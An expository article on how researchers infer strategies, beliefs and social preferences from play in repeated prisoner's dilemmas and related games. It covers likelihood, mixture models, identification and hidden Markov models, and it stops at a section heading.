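# Inferring strategies and social preferences from observed game play

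## What is inferred when we watch someone play?

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use games to study how people treat one another when their interests partly conflict. A game in this sense is a set of rules that specify who moves, which moves each player can make, and how many points or how much money each combination of moves earns. An observer records the moves, usually to learn which strategy a player was following, whether the player cared about the other person's earnings, or what the player expected the other person to do. Inferring any of these from the moves requires assumptions, and much of the dispute in this field is about those assumptions.

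### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the player's points first and the co-player's second.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player who cares only about points should defect, because defecting earns more whether the co-player cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). Yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Other numbers in the same order also make a prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, note a common further requirement, that a player earns more from two rounds of mutual cooperation than from exploiting the co-player in one round and being exploited in another. Here the totals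 are 6 and 5, so taking turns exploiting each other is worse than cooperating.

According to Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, the game began as an experiment around 1950, when two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, devised the payoffs and had the same two partners play over a hundred rounds. The experiment was meant to test the equilibrium theory of the mathematician John Nash, who later pointed out that a theory of a single round might not apply to repeated play.

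In the indefinitely repeated game, the pair plays another round with a fixed continuation probability, δ, so nobody knows in advance which round will be the last. One whole repeated game with the same co-player is called a supergame, and with δ = 0.75 it lasts four rounds on average. If the co-player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good, a player who always cooperates can expect 4 × 3 = 12 points. A player who defects from the start can expect only 8, with 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of three further expected rounds. A selfish player therefore does better by cooperating, and with these payoffs cooperation is at least as good as defection for any δ of 0.5 or more.

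People do respond to δ, and more strongly with practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers and estimated first-round cooperation for a single set of payoffs. Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased the estimated cooperation rate from about 49% to 62% in people's first supergame, and from about 20% to 81% in their fifteenth.

Four other games recur in this literature, and Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, set out their rules:

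- **Dictator game.** One player divides a sum of money between herself and a recipient. The recipient has no move.
- **Ultimatum game.** A proposer offers a responder part of a sum. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; if not, both get nothing.
- **Trust game.** A trustor chooses how much of an endowment to send to a trustee, and the experimenter multiplies the amount, usually by three. The trustee then chooses how much to send back.
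- **Public goods game.** Each member of a group chooses how much of an endowment to pay into a common account. The experimenter multiplies the total, by more than one but less than the number of members, and shares it out equally, so each contribution enriches the group and costs the contributor.

### Strategy, preference, belief and error

A strategy is a complete rule that says what a player does after every possible history of the game. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, define it formally as a function from every finite history to a probability of cooperating in the next round. "Every" is a demanding word, since most histories never occur and the observer never sees what the player would have done after them. A handful of strategies have names:

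- Always cooperate and always defect ignore the co-player's moves.
- Tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the co-player's last move.
- Grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for the rest of the supergame.
- Win-stay-lose-shift: cooperate first and after rounds in which both players made the same move; otherwise defect.
- Semi-grim: mostly cooperate after mutual cooperation, mostly defect after mutual defection, and cooperate with one middling probability after any round in which only one player cooperated.

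Preferences are the player's ranking of the possible outcomes, and a utility function puts numbers on that ranking. The experimenter sets the points but not the utilities. As Thielmann and colleagues stress, game theory does not require a rational player to want money. Someone who gives up income to help another person may still be maximising utility. A social preference is one that depends on what other people receive or do, as well as on one's own payoff. Beliefs are the player's expectations about the co-player. Error covers the moves that strategy, preferences and beliefs do not account for. A tremble is a move that departs from the player's strategy.

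A strategy describes what a player does, while preferences and beliefs may explain why, so "she plays tit-for-tat" and "she is selfish" can both be true.

Suppose a player cooperates in the first round of a supergame with δ = 0.75. She may care only about her own points and believe that her co-player plays grim trigger, in which case cooperating earns her more (12 points against 8, as calculated above). Or she may expect the co-player to defect but value the co-player's points as much as her own. Cooperating gives the higher joint total whether the co-player cooperates (6 rather than 5) or defects (5 rather than 2). She may also have meant to defect and pressed the wrong key. Every strategy on the list except always defect permits this opening move.

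More data of the same sort may not reveal players' motives. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrated this with the ultimatum game. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had interpreted as a taste for fairness. He imagined six types of proposer, combining two utility functions with three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. One utility function counts only the proposer's own money. The other is the product of the two players' earnings, a strong form of fairness. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four care only about their own money.

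For example, suppose a greedy proposer has $10 to divide and believes that an offer of $1 has a 10% chance of acceptance, an offer of $2 a 20% chance, and so on. On average, offering $5 earns her $2.50 (50% of $5), while offering $4 (40% of $6) or $6 (60% of $4) earns her $2.40, so she offers an even split.

This limits a claim by Thielmann and colleagues, who count it an advantage of economic games that choices express a preference without wide-ranging auxiliary assumptions. The claim is roughly right for the dictator game, where the recipient cannot react. But when the outcome depends on somebody else's move, inferring a preference always requires an assumption about beliefs. Thielmann and colleagues themselves warn that the same behaviour can have several motives.

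### Likelihood

Players make mistakes, so a single move that departs from a proposed strategy does not rule it out. Researchers therefore calculate the strategy's likelihood, which is the probability of the observed moves if the player were using that strategy.

Suppose a player defects only in round 3 of five rounds and cooperates in the others, while the co-player defects only in round 2. Assume that under any strategy, the player has a 10% chance in each round of making the opposite move by mistake, called a tremble. The likelihood of the player's moves under a strategy is then the product of 0.9 for each move that fits the strategy and 0.1 for each move that doesn't.

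| Strategy | Moves that fit | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 5 of 5 | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 |
| Always cooperate | 4 of 5 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 4 of 5 | 0.066 |
| Grim trigger | 3 of 5 | 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.007 |
| Always defect | 1 of 5 | 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00009 |

These moves are nine times as probable under tit-for-tat as under always cooperate. The chance that the player uses tit-for-tat also depends on how common each strategy is, so this ratio alone doesn't establish that the chance is 59%.

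The tremble rate need not be 10% either. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the rate that makes the data most probable. For always cooperate, which mispredicts one move in five, that rate is 20%, and the likelihood rises to 0.082. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) distinguish this parameter estimation from model comparison, which is used to find which of several models describes the data best. Formal comparisons penalise complexity, because a model with enough free parameters will fit noise.

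Random noise can easily look like differences between subjects. Backhaus and Breitmoser simulated 100 subjects who each tossed a fair coin four times, then used a standard clustering algorithm to group them by their share of heads. In every run, the algorithm found at least three types of subject, with heads rates near 15%, 50% and 85%. A finite mixture model, which uses likelihood to estimate the share of each type in a population, accounted for having only four tosses per subject and correctly found one type. But likelihood only ranks the candidate strategies researchers include. Backhaus and Breitmoser point out that if the candidates are always defect and tit-for-tat, the method will assign every subject to one of them, even if nobody played either.

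### The logit choice rule

A tremble has the same probability whether the mistake costs one point or a thousand. That is crude, and the usual alternative makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. Its ancestry, as Goeree and colleagues tell it, is in psychological experiments in which people compared the intensity of two lights or two sounds and answered less consistently the closer the two were. With expected utilities in place of brightness, the logit choice rule gives the probability of cooperating as

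P(cooperate) = exp(λU_C) / [exp(λU_C) + exp(λU_D)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(U_C − U_D))]

where U_C and U_D are the expected utilities of cooperating and defecting, and λ is the precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random. As λ grows, the player comes close to always taking the better option. (Psychologists call the same formula softmax.)

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player who thinks the co-player is equally likely to cooperate or defect expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 from cooperating and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 from defecting. The probability that this player cooperates is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18%, when λ = 1, and falls to about 1% when λ = 3.

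### When is a parameter identified?

The logit rule combines preferences, beliefs and error in one formula, but whether we can estimate all three at once depends on whether they are identified. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, roughly describes identification as whether we would know the parameter if we knew the whole population from which the data come. A parameter is identified when only one value of it is compatible with the data the model would generate. This question comes before estimation, and a larger sample does not help if the parameter is not identified.

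In this example, a player's utility is her own points plus w times the co-player's points, so a selfish player has w = 0. For three such players, the table shows the chance of cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma and the chance of giving away the point in a dictator game, where the player has one point to keep or hand over.

| Weight w | Belief that the co-player cooperates | Precision λ | Cooperates | Gives the point |
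|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 18% | 27% |
| 0.21 | 50% | 2 | 18% | 17% |
| 0.33 | 100% | 1.5 | 18% | 27% |

The three players are observationally equivalent in the prisoner's dilemma, so even a million choices in that game would not distinguish the selfish player from the other two. The dictator choice distinguishes the second player from the selfish one if λ is the same in both tasks, which is an assumption. It does not distinguish the third player, who cares about the co-player but is certain the co-player will cooperate, and so expects a larger gain from defecting. The observer has to know what she believes to tell her apart from the selfish player.

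Inferring strategies raises the same difficulty. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift all cooperate in every round with a partner who never defects. If neither player makes errors, we cannot tell these strategies apart by watching them play such a partner, however many supergames we observe.

Researchers often fill the gap by assuming that players' beliefs are correct. Manski finds this generally implausible because players, like researchers, have to learn from limited data. He recommends asking people to state their expectations as probabilities. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) did this for repeated prisoner's dilemmas in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. Subjects' beliefs about the co-player's next action were generally accurate, which gives the assumption some support. But their beliefs about the co-player's whole strategy varied substantially between subjects,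 and helped make sense of the strategies they chose themselves.

A researcher without such data can still narrow the answer to a range. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* describes a method for games of proposal and response that does not assume players' beliefs are correct. In general, the method does not identify the share of each type of player, but it places informative bounds on those shares. It still requires some model, and Lewbel holds that identification always does, even in pure experiments.

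### Describing, predicting and explaining

How much of this matters depends on the researcher's goal. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes summarising data compactly, forecasting new observations, and testing a causal account of how the data arose. A model can do well at one of these and badly at another.

Semi-grim play describes behaviour, including a middling probability of cooperating. Backhaus and Breitmoser treat randomisation as the best description available to an outside observer. They do not claim that players randomise in their heads, and subjects may experience every choice as deliberate.

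A false model can predict better than a true one. Shmueli splits the expected squared error of a forecast into irreducible noise, the squared bias of the model, and the variance that comes from estimating it on a limited sample. If the coins in the earlier example differ slightly, with heads rates between 45% and 55%, treating them all as fair is wrong but adds at most 0.05² = 0.0025 to the error. Estimating each coin's rate from its own four tosses is unbiased but adds about 0.06. Researchers have run contests that judge models by how well they predict choices. In *A Choice Prediction Competition for Social Preferences in Simple Extensive Form Games*, the best baseline model assumed that each choice came from one of several simple rules, including rational choice and trying to maximise the joint payoff.

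Explaining play requires more than describing it, because a causal account also has implications for games that nobody has played yet. Two people may have cooperated in every round so far, one because she expects retaliation if she defects and the other because she values the co-player's points as much as her own. The same strategy describes both and predicts their play equally well as long as the game stays the same. If they learn that the next round is the last, the first has a reason to defect but the second does not.

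## How are the shares of repeated-game strategies estimated?

Researchers can rarely tell from a few rounds of play which strategy one person is using, but they can estimate how common each strategy is from the moves of many people. Strategy frequency estimation does this with a finite mixture model whose types are repeated-game strategies. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) applied this method to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Dvorak's *stratEst*, which documents a free software package of the same name, that study made the method the standard way to analyse choices in the game.

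### From moves to a likelihood

The researcher starts with a list of candidate strategies. For each player and each candidate, she works out what the strategy prescribed in every round, given the history up to that point, and counts how often the player did it. If player i made T_i moves, of which f_ik fit strategy k, and the tremble rate is ε, the likelihood of those moves under strategy k is

L_ik = (1 − ε)^(f_ik) × ε^(T_i − f_ik)

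James Bland notes in the textbook chapter *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation* that the researcher needs only to count how many of a player's choices fit a strategy and how many don't, because their order makes no difference. He keeps ε, the probability that a choice departs from the player's strategy, below 0.5, so that players follow their strategy more often than not. The counts cover all of a player's supergames because the standard model assumes that she never changes strategy.

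Nobody knows which strategy player i uses, so the model averages her likelihoods over the candidates, weighting each by its unknown share p_k. Multiplying over all players and taking logarithms gives

ln L = Σ_i ln( Σ_k p_k L_ik )

The estimates are the shares (which must add up to one) and the tremble rate that make this number as large as possible.

Suppose Ann plays C, C, C, D, C and her co-player plays C, C, D, C, C, where C means cooperate and D means defect. The tremble rate is 0.1.

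| Strategy | Prescribed moves | Moves that fit | Likelihood | Chance that Ann uses it, if all four are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C, C, C, D, C | 5 | 0.590 | 82% |
| Grim trigger | C, C, C, D, D | 4 | 0.066 | 9% |
| Always cooperate | C, C, C, C, C | 4 | 0.066 | 9% |
| Always defect | D, D, D, D, D | 1 | 0.00009 | 0.01% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each likelihood by the strategy's share and divides by the sum of these products. With equal shares, the chance of tit-for-tat is 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.066 + 0.066 + 0.00009), or about 82%. If instead 80% of the population always cooperate, 10% play tit-for-tat and 5% play each of the other two strategies, Ann's one defection is more likely to be a slip, and the chance that she plays tit-for-tat falls to 51%.

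Ben and his co-player both cooperate in all five rounds, so tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperate each have a likelihood of 0.9⁵ = 0.590, compared with 0.00001 for always defect. If the four strategies are equally common, the probability that Ben uses each of the first three is one in three.

### Expectation-maximisation

The best estimate of the shares depends on who is using which strategy, and the best guess about who is using which strategy depends on the shares. Expectation-maximisation deals with this by going back and forth between the two. In Dvorak's package it works as follows:

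1. Start with random values for the shares and the tremble rate.
2. For each player, calculate the chance that she uses each strategy: θ_ik = p_k L_ik / Σ_j p_j L_ij. This is the expectation step.
3. Set each share to the average of these chances over the N players: p_k = (1/N) Σ_i θ_ik. Set the tremble rate to the proportion of moves that do not fit, weighting each strategy's misfits by θ_ik. This is the maximisation step.
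4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood has almost stopped rising.

In a sample of just Ann and Ben, with the tremble rate held at 0.1 and all four shares starting at 25%, the chance of playing tit-for-tat is 82% for Ann and 33% for Ben. The strategy's new share is the average, 58%. With that share, the chances rise to 92% for Ann and 58% for Ben, and the average rises to 75%. The next update raises the share to 86%, and it keeps climbing towards 100%. Ben's moves are no evidence for tit-for-tat over grim trigger, so he ends up classified as a tit-for-tat player only because Ann probably is one.

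If everyone in the sample played like Ben, the estimated shares would be arbitrary. The expectation step would divide each player among the three tied strategies in proportion to the strategies' current shares, and averaging over players would return the same shares. An algorithm that started at 60% tit-for-tat, 30% grim trigger and 10% always cooperate would stop there, although every other split among the three fits equally well.

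Even when one answer fits the data best, the algorithm can miss it. Each step raises the log-likelihood, so the process may end on a local peak that is lower than the highest one. Dvorak's package therefore makes many short runs from different starting points and continues from the best of them.

Dvorak's package can estimate the effects of personal characteristics together with the strategies. Researchers can also assign each player to her most probable strategy and then test whether, say, women or economics students use it more, but Dvorak warns that this two-step approach underestimates such effects when the classification is noisy.

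### Six treatments and six candidates

In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, 266 students at New York University played prisoner's dilemmas for money. Mutual defection paid each player 25 points. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 points and the cooperator got 12. The six treatments combined a payoff of 32, 40 or 48 points for mutual cooperation with a continuation probability of 0.5 or 0.75. Each subject played between 23 and 77 supergames under one treatment, with a new randomly chosen co-player each time.

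Dal Bó and Fréchette had to restrict the list of strategies they considered, because a finite number of moves cannot distinguish among infinitely many strategies. They chose six prominent in the theoretical literature: the four in Ann's table, win-stay-lose-shift, and T2, which answers a defection with two rounds of defection and then cooperates again.

They estimated the shares only from supergames that began after a subject had played 110 rounds. A model in which nobody changes strategy would fit earlier play badly, because subjects were still learning. For example, with a continuation probability of 0.5 and 32 points for mutual cooperation, first-round cooperation fell from 29% in supergames that began within the first ten rounds to 5.5% in those that began in rounds 111 to 120.

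| | δ = 0.5, 32 points | δ = 0.5, 40 points | δ = 0.5, 48 points | δ = 0.75, 32 points | δ = 0.75, 40 points | δ = 0.75, 48 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 92% | 78% | 53% | 65% | 11% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 30% | 8% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 12% |
| Tit-for-tat | 8% | 10% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 56% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
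| T2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Tremble rate | 6% | 14% | 9% | 10% | 9% | 3% |

(The study reports noise as a parameter γ, which corresponds to a tremble rate of 1/[1 + exp(1/γ)].)

Always defect is most common in the one treatment where selfish players cannot sustain cooperation in equilibrium. It disappears where cooperation earns the most and the game lasts longest. These differences are large and consistent with the raw cooperation rates.

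The division among the cooperative strategies is much less certain. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated their standard errors by bootstrapping, which treats the sample as if it were the population. Usually, the researcher draws subjects from the original sample with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then estimates the shares again. After many repetitions, the standard deviation of each share's estimates serves as its standard error. The researcher draws whole subjects instead of single moves because one person's moves are not independent of one another.

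With δ = 0.75 and 40 points for mutual cooperation, the standard error of the estimated share is 10 percentage points for always defect, 20 for grim trigger and 19 for tit-for-tat. Grim trigger's estimated share of 27% is therefore not significantly different from zero. Many of these subjects were probably in Ben's position, cooperating with partners who never defected.

Always defect and tit-for-tat together account for 80% of the data. Dal Bó and Fréchette tested the hypothesis that subjects used only these two strategies. They could not reject it at the 5% level in any treatment, but could at the 10% level in two. With standard errors this large, failing to reject the hypothesis is weak evidence for it.

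### Adding noise to see how people react to defection

In the main treatments of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had a computer reverse each intended move with probability 1/8. Even two committed cooperators would therefore soon face a defection and have to respond. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but saw only the co-player's final move. The researchers recorded the intended moves, so these reversals do not count as trembles.

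The 384 subjects played with a continuation probability of 7/8, so supergames lasted about eight rounds. With a probability of 1/2, many would have ended within three rounds, too soon to show how far back players look. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the co-player received 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as much, depending on the treatment. At the ratio of 4, the researchers also ran sessions with a noise rate of 1/16 and with no noise.

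The researchers fitted 20 candidate strategies to each subject's last four supergames. Some came from theory and others from a questionnaire, in which many subjects wrote that they gave a co-player the benefit of the doubt after a first defection. The researchers therefore added lenient strategies, which do not retaliate at once. For example, tit-for-two-tats defects only after the co-player defects twice in a row, and a lenient grim trigger defects permanently only after two or three consecutive rounds in which either player defected. They also classed strategies as forgiving if they return to cooperation after punishing, as tit-for-tat does, although it is not lenient.

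When the noise rate was 1/8, the estimated share of lenient strategies was 18% at the lowest benefit-to-cost ratio, where always defect is the only equilibrium, and between 60% and 63% at the other three ratios. No subjects appeared to play win-stay-lose-shift, although it was an equilibrium at the highest ratio and evolutionary theorists have favoured it. The next table covers only the highest ratio.

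| | No noise | Noise 1/16 | Noise 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects kept cooperating after the co-player's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Subjects returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies, including always cooperate | 40% | 82% | 63% |
| Estimated share of tit-for-two-tats and tit-for-three-tats | 0% | 66% | 29% |
| Estimated share of tit-for-tat | 14% | 4% | 7% |

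The first two rows count what subjects did in the relevant situations. These counts do not depend on the list of candidate strategies, so it is reassuring that the estimated shares follow the same pattern.

Noise therefore produced the situations in which strategies differ, but it also changed how people behaved in them, since a defection that might be an accident is easier to excuse. The lenient strategies found with noise are good evidence about how people play noisy games, but they don't show more clearly what people do in games without noise.

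Researchers can also use the estimated shares to calculate what each strategy would earn against the population. At the highest ratio and a noise rate of 1/8, Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that always defect would earn about 29% less than tit-for-two-tats, yet they estimated the share of always defect at 23%. They attributed this to incomplete learning, since someone who rarely cooperates has little chance to discover that cooperating earns more.

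That 23% is too high for the model they fitted. Dvorak repeated the estimation with his package and found a solution with a higher likelihood, in which always defect has a share of 14%. The lenient strategies together have 64%, almost the same as before. He reproduced the published shares for the other three ratios and for all six of Dal Bó and Fréchette's treatments.

### Some people tremble more than others

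The standard model gives everyone in a treatment the same tremble rate ε, which affects how much each move counts. Each move that fits one strategy but not another multiplies the odds in favor of the first by (1 − ε)/ε. This factor is 9 when ε is 0.1, 49 when it is 0.02, and 2.3 when it is 0.3. With equal shares, the chance that Ann plays tit-for-tat would be 96% if she trembled 2% of the time, but 53% if she trembled 30% of the time. A common rate of 10% makes the model too confident about players who tremble more often than that and not confident enough about those who tremble less.

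Bland (2020), in *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*, let the tremble rate differ from subject to subject. He compared 60 specifications and selected one that uses the six strategies from the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette and lets the distribution of trembles depend on the strategy. This is plausible because always defect requires no memory, while other strategies require a player to keep track of the co-player's moves.

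Letting tremble rates vary between individuals seems to have little effect on the estimated shares. In his textbook chapter, Bland re-estimated Dal Bó and Fréchette's six treatments with a common tremble rate and again with individual rates drawn from a distribution between 0 and 0.5. No share changed by as much as four percentage points. His Bayesian prior, which gives each of the six strategies an expected share of one sixth, made a bigger difference. In the treatment where cooperation paid best and the game lasted longest, he estimated tit-for-tat's share at 46%, compared with 56% originally. A mild prior can move an estimate that far only when the data provide little information about it.

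### Choosing the candidates

The list of candidate strategies matters more. Fudenberg and colleagues also applied their wider list to Dal Bó and Fréchette's data. The table compares the two sets of estimates for the treatment with δ = 0.75 and 40 points for mutual cooperation. The samples differ slightly because the re-analysis used each subject's last eight supergames.

| Strategy | Original six candidates | Wider list |
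|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 11% | 11% |
| Always cooperate | 30% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 27% | 4% |
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 21% |
| Tit-for-tat with two rounds of punishment | not on the list | 35% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | not on the list | 22% |
| Defect first, then tit-for-tat | not on the list | 8% |

No subjects are now estimated to cooperate unconditionally, and more than half of the population is estimated to use strategies that were not on the original list. The share of always defect is unchanged, and in the other five treatments it differs by at most about four percentage points between the two lists. Researchers can therefore put considerable trust in estimates of how many people always defect, but much less in estimates of which cooperative strategy the rest use.

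Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, describe a still larger gap between two estimates based on data from one of these treatments. One team estimated that 55% of subjects play tit-for-tat, while another researcher, who included strategies that randomise among the candidates, estimated that 90% play semi-grim. Results are more uniform among studies that allow only strategies without randomisation. Romero and Rosokha cite a review of 17 treatments, in 15 of which tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect account for most behaviour.

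Adding every conceivable strategy is no solution, since some will fit by luck and many will be nearly indistinguishable in short games. Dvorak's package can prune a long list with a criterion that penalises complexity, such as the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 ln L + ln(n) × (number of free parameters)

where n is the number of observations and lower values are better. The package fits the full list, tries leaving out each strategy in turn, and drops one for good if this lowers the criterion. It repeats this until no further omission helps. The procedure protects against a list that is too long, but it cannot supply a strategy that the researcher never thought of. For that, Fudenberg and colleagues' questionnaire was more useful.

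### Recovering known shares

The true shares in a human population are unknown, so researchers test the method on simulated players whose strategies they have chosen. Fudenberg and colleagues assigned strategies to 60 computer agents in proportions similar to those they had estimated for people. They had the agents play four supergames of 5, 11, 8 and 9 rounds with a noise rate of 1/8, then estimated the shares from the agents' moves.

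The estimates were close to the true shares. In the simulation modelled on the treatment with a ratio of 2.5, always defect had a true share of 13% and an estimate of 13%. Tit-for-two-tats had a true share of 17% and an estimate of 19%, and a variant that punishes twice had a true share of 13% and an estimate of 9%. In all four simulations, the noticeable errors came from confusing lenient strategies with each other. The researchers concluded that with this much data the method detects strategies with a share of 5% or more, but may miss rarer ones.

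However, the test was easier than the real task, because the estimated tremble rate was practically zero for the simulated agents but between 9% and 12% for the human subjects.

Dvorak tested his package on simulated data with trembles. He generated 10,000 samples of 100 players, each playing ten supergames of five rounds. Some players chose at random with a fixed probability, while the others followed a simple rule and trembled up to 25% of the time. The estimated share differed from the best possible estimate for the sample by about 0.1 percentage points on average. The standard errors were about the right size, since tests at the 5% level wrongly rejected the true share in 5.4% of samples with the package's analytic standard errors and 5.5% with bootstrapped ones. But these two strategies are different enough to be easy to tell apart, and the result does not apply to a list with several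 versions of grim trigger.

All of these simulated players used a strategy on the list. Fudenberg and colleagues also simulated players using a strategy not on the list, generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after the co-player cooperates and sometimes cooperates after a defection. The method classified these players as using tit-for-three-tats, a rule with no randomness and a memory three times as long. When the researchers added randomising strategies to the list, the method could distinguish the two strategies, and most of the leniency in their human data still came from strategies with longer memories.

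## How are strategies represented, and do players randomise?

As the simulation of generous tit-for-tat showed, how researchers represent strategies affects what they can find in the data. The choice matters most in the debate among economists over whether people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma follow fixed rules or randomise.

### Finite automata

A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the moves in one round determine the state for the next. Tit-for-tat needs two states:

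| State | Move | If the co-player cooperates | If the co-player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | Stay in 1 | Go to 2 |
| 2 | Defect | Go to 1 | Stay in 2 |

The always-defect strategy needs only one state. Grim trigger has two, and a defection by either player moves it permanently to the second, where it defects. Tit-for-two-tats needs a third state, in which the player still cooperates after a single defection by the co-player. Automata can also count, so four states are enough for a player who cooperates for three rounds and then defects for good. But no finite automaton can represent a player who cooperates only while the co-player has cooperated more often than she has defected, because the difference between the two counts has no upper limit.

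There are 64 ways to fill in a table like this one with two states and 5,832 with three, though many of them describe the same behaviour. A researcher therefore needs a rule for choosing among them. Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006) used one to analyse trust game experiments in *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*. As Romero and Rosokha describe the method, it selects the best-fitting set of strategies, with a penalty that grows with the size of the set.

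Suppose that, out of 100 supergames, the best single automaton reproduces the moves in 60, the best pair in 85, the best three in 90 and the best four in 91. If the researcher subtracts 4 points for each automaton, the scores are 56, 77, 78 and 75, and she keeps three. If she subtracts 6 points for each, the scores are 54, 73, 72 and 67, and she keeps two. The number of strategies she reports therefore depends partly on the penalty she chose.

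In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, subjects built finite-state models to fit game histories. They identified unconditional, punishment and counting strategies, but when several strategies fitted equally well, they tended to infer a punishment strategy.

### Memory-one vectors

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round, so five cooperation probabilities describe it completely, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round (cc, cd, dc and dd). The player's own move is written first, so "cd" means that she cooperated and the co-player defected.

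| Strategy | First round | After cc | After cd | After dc | After dd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Semi-grim (an example) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A strategy is pure if it never randomises, so every entry is 0 or 1. There are 32 pure vectors, but some of them describe the same behaviour. For example, (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) produces the same behaviour as always defect. This player defects in the first round and after dc and dd, so unless she trembles she never reaches cc or cd, where she would cooperate. Backhaus and Breitmoser removed such duplicates, along with strategies that cooperate in some situations but defect after mutual cooperation, and were left with ten.

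Vectors can express randomisation but not a longer memory, and a player with a longer memory can look random to an observer who records only the last round. One of Romero and Rosokha's subjects wrote a strategy that always defects, except after two consecutive dc rounds, in which she defected and the co-player cooperated. The strategy is deterministic, but in simulated play it cooperates after about 31% of dc rounds, as a player who randomised could.

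The usual estimates can also miss longer rules. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Romero and Rosokha, 2017), subjects constructed pure strategies of any length for supergames with δ = 0.95. Many wrote strategies that behaved like tit-for-tat or grim trigger in most situations, but a significant proportion included a rule to defect after several rounds of mutual cooperation. These rules rarely came into play, but they helped explain why cooperation declined within long supergames. In simulations, they changed cooperation rates, sometimes without changing the estimated strategy shares.

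### Hidden Markov models

Unlike the standard mixture model, a hidden Markov model allows a player to switch between strategies that the researcher does not observe. The probability of each switch depends only on her current strategy. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2014), in *A hidden Markov model for the detection of pure and mixed strategy*, used this model for games in which players repeatedly choose Left or Right. It has three components:

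- π(j) is the probability of starting with strategy j.
- P(j, k) is the probability of moving from strategy j to strategy k after a round.
- B(j) is the probability of choosing Left under strategy j.

If y₁, …, y_T are a player's moves and s₁, …, s_T her hidden strategies, the likelihood of the moves is

L = Σ_s π(s₁) Pr(y₁ | s₁) × Π_{t=2…T} P(s_{t−1}, s_t) Pr(y_t | s_t)

where the sum runs over every possible sequence of hidden strategies.

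Suppose the candidate strategies are always playing Left, always playing Right and flipping a fair coin. A player is equally likely to start with any of them. After each round she keeps her strategy with probability 0.9 and switches to each of the others with probability 0.05. The table gives the joint probability of the moves and each of two possible explanations.

| Moves | Pure strategies, switching whenever the move changes | Fair coin throughout |
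|---|---|---|
| L L L L R R R R | 0.0089 | 0.0006 |
| L R R L R L L R | 0.00000008 | 0.0006 |

Both sequences contain four Lefts and four Rights, so only the order of moves can distinguish them. For the first sequence, a single switch between pure strategies is 14 times as probable as the coin. For the second, the coin is over 7,000 times as probable as five switches.

Three strategies and 20 rounds already give about 3.5 billion possible hidden sequences. Shachat and colleagues avoided adding them up by repeatedly drawing a plausible sequence given provisional values of π, P and B, then drawing new values given that sequence. The draws eventually settle into the distribution of values that the data support.

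Their subjects played against a computer that randomised in the proportions of the game's Nash equilibrium. The subjects knew they faced a computer but not how it chose. The estimates showed substantial amounts of both pure and randomised play, with little switching between the two. When subjects randomised, they used equal probabilities more often than the equilibrium ones. Against this opponent Left and Right earn the same on average, so subjects lost nothing by randomising. In the prisoner's dilemma a move also affects what the co-player does later, so people may be less willing to randomise.

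### The case for semi-grim

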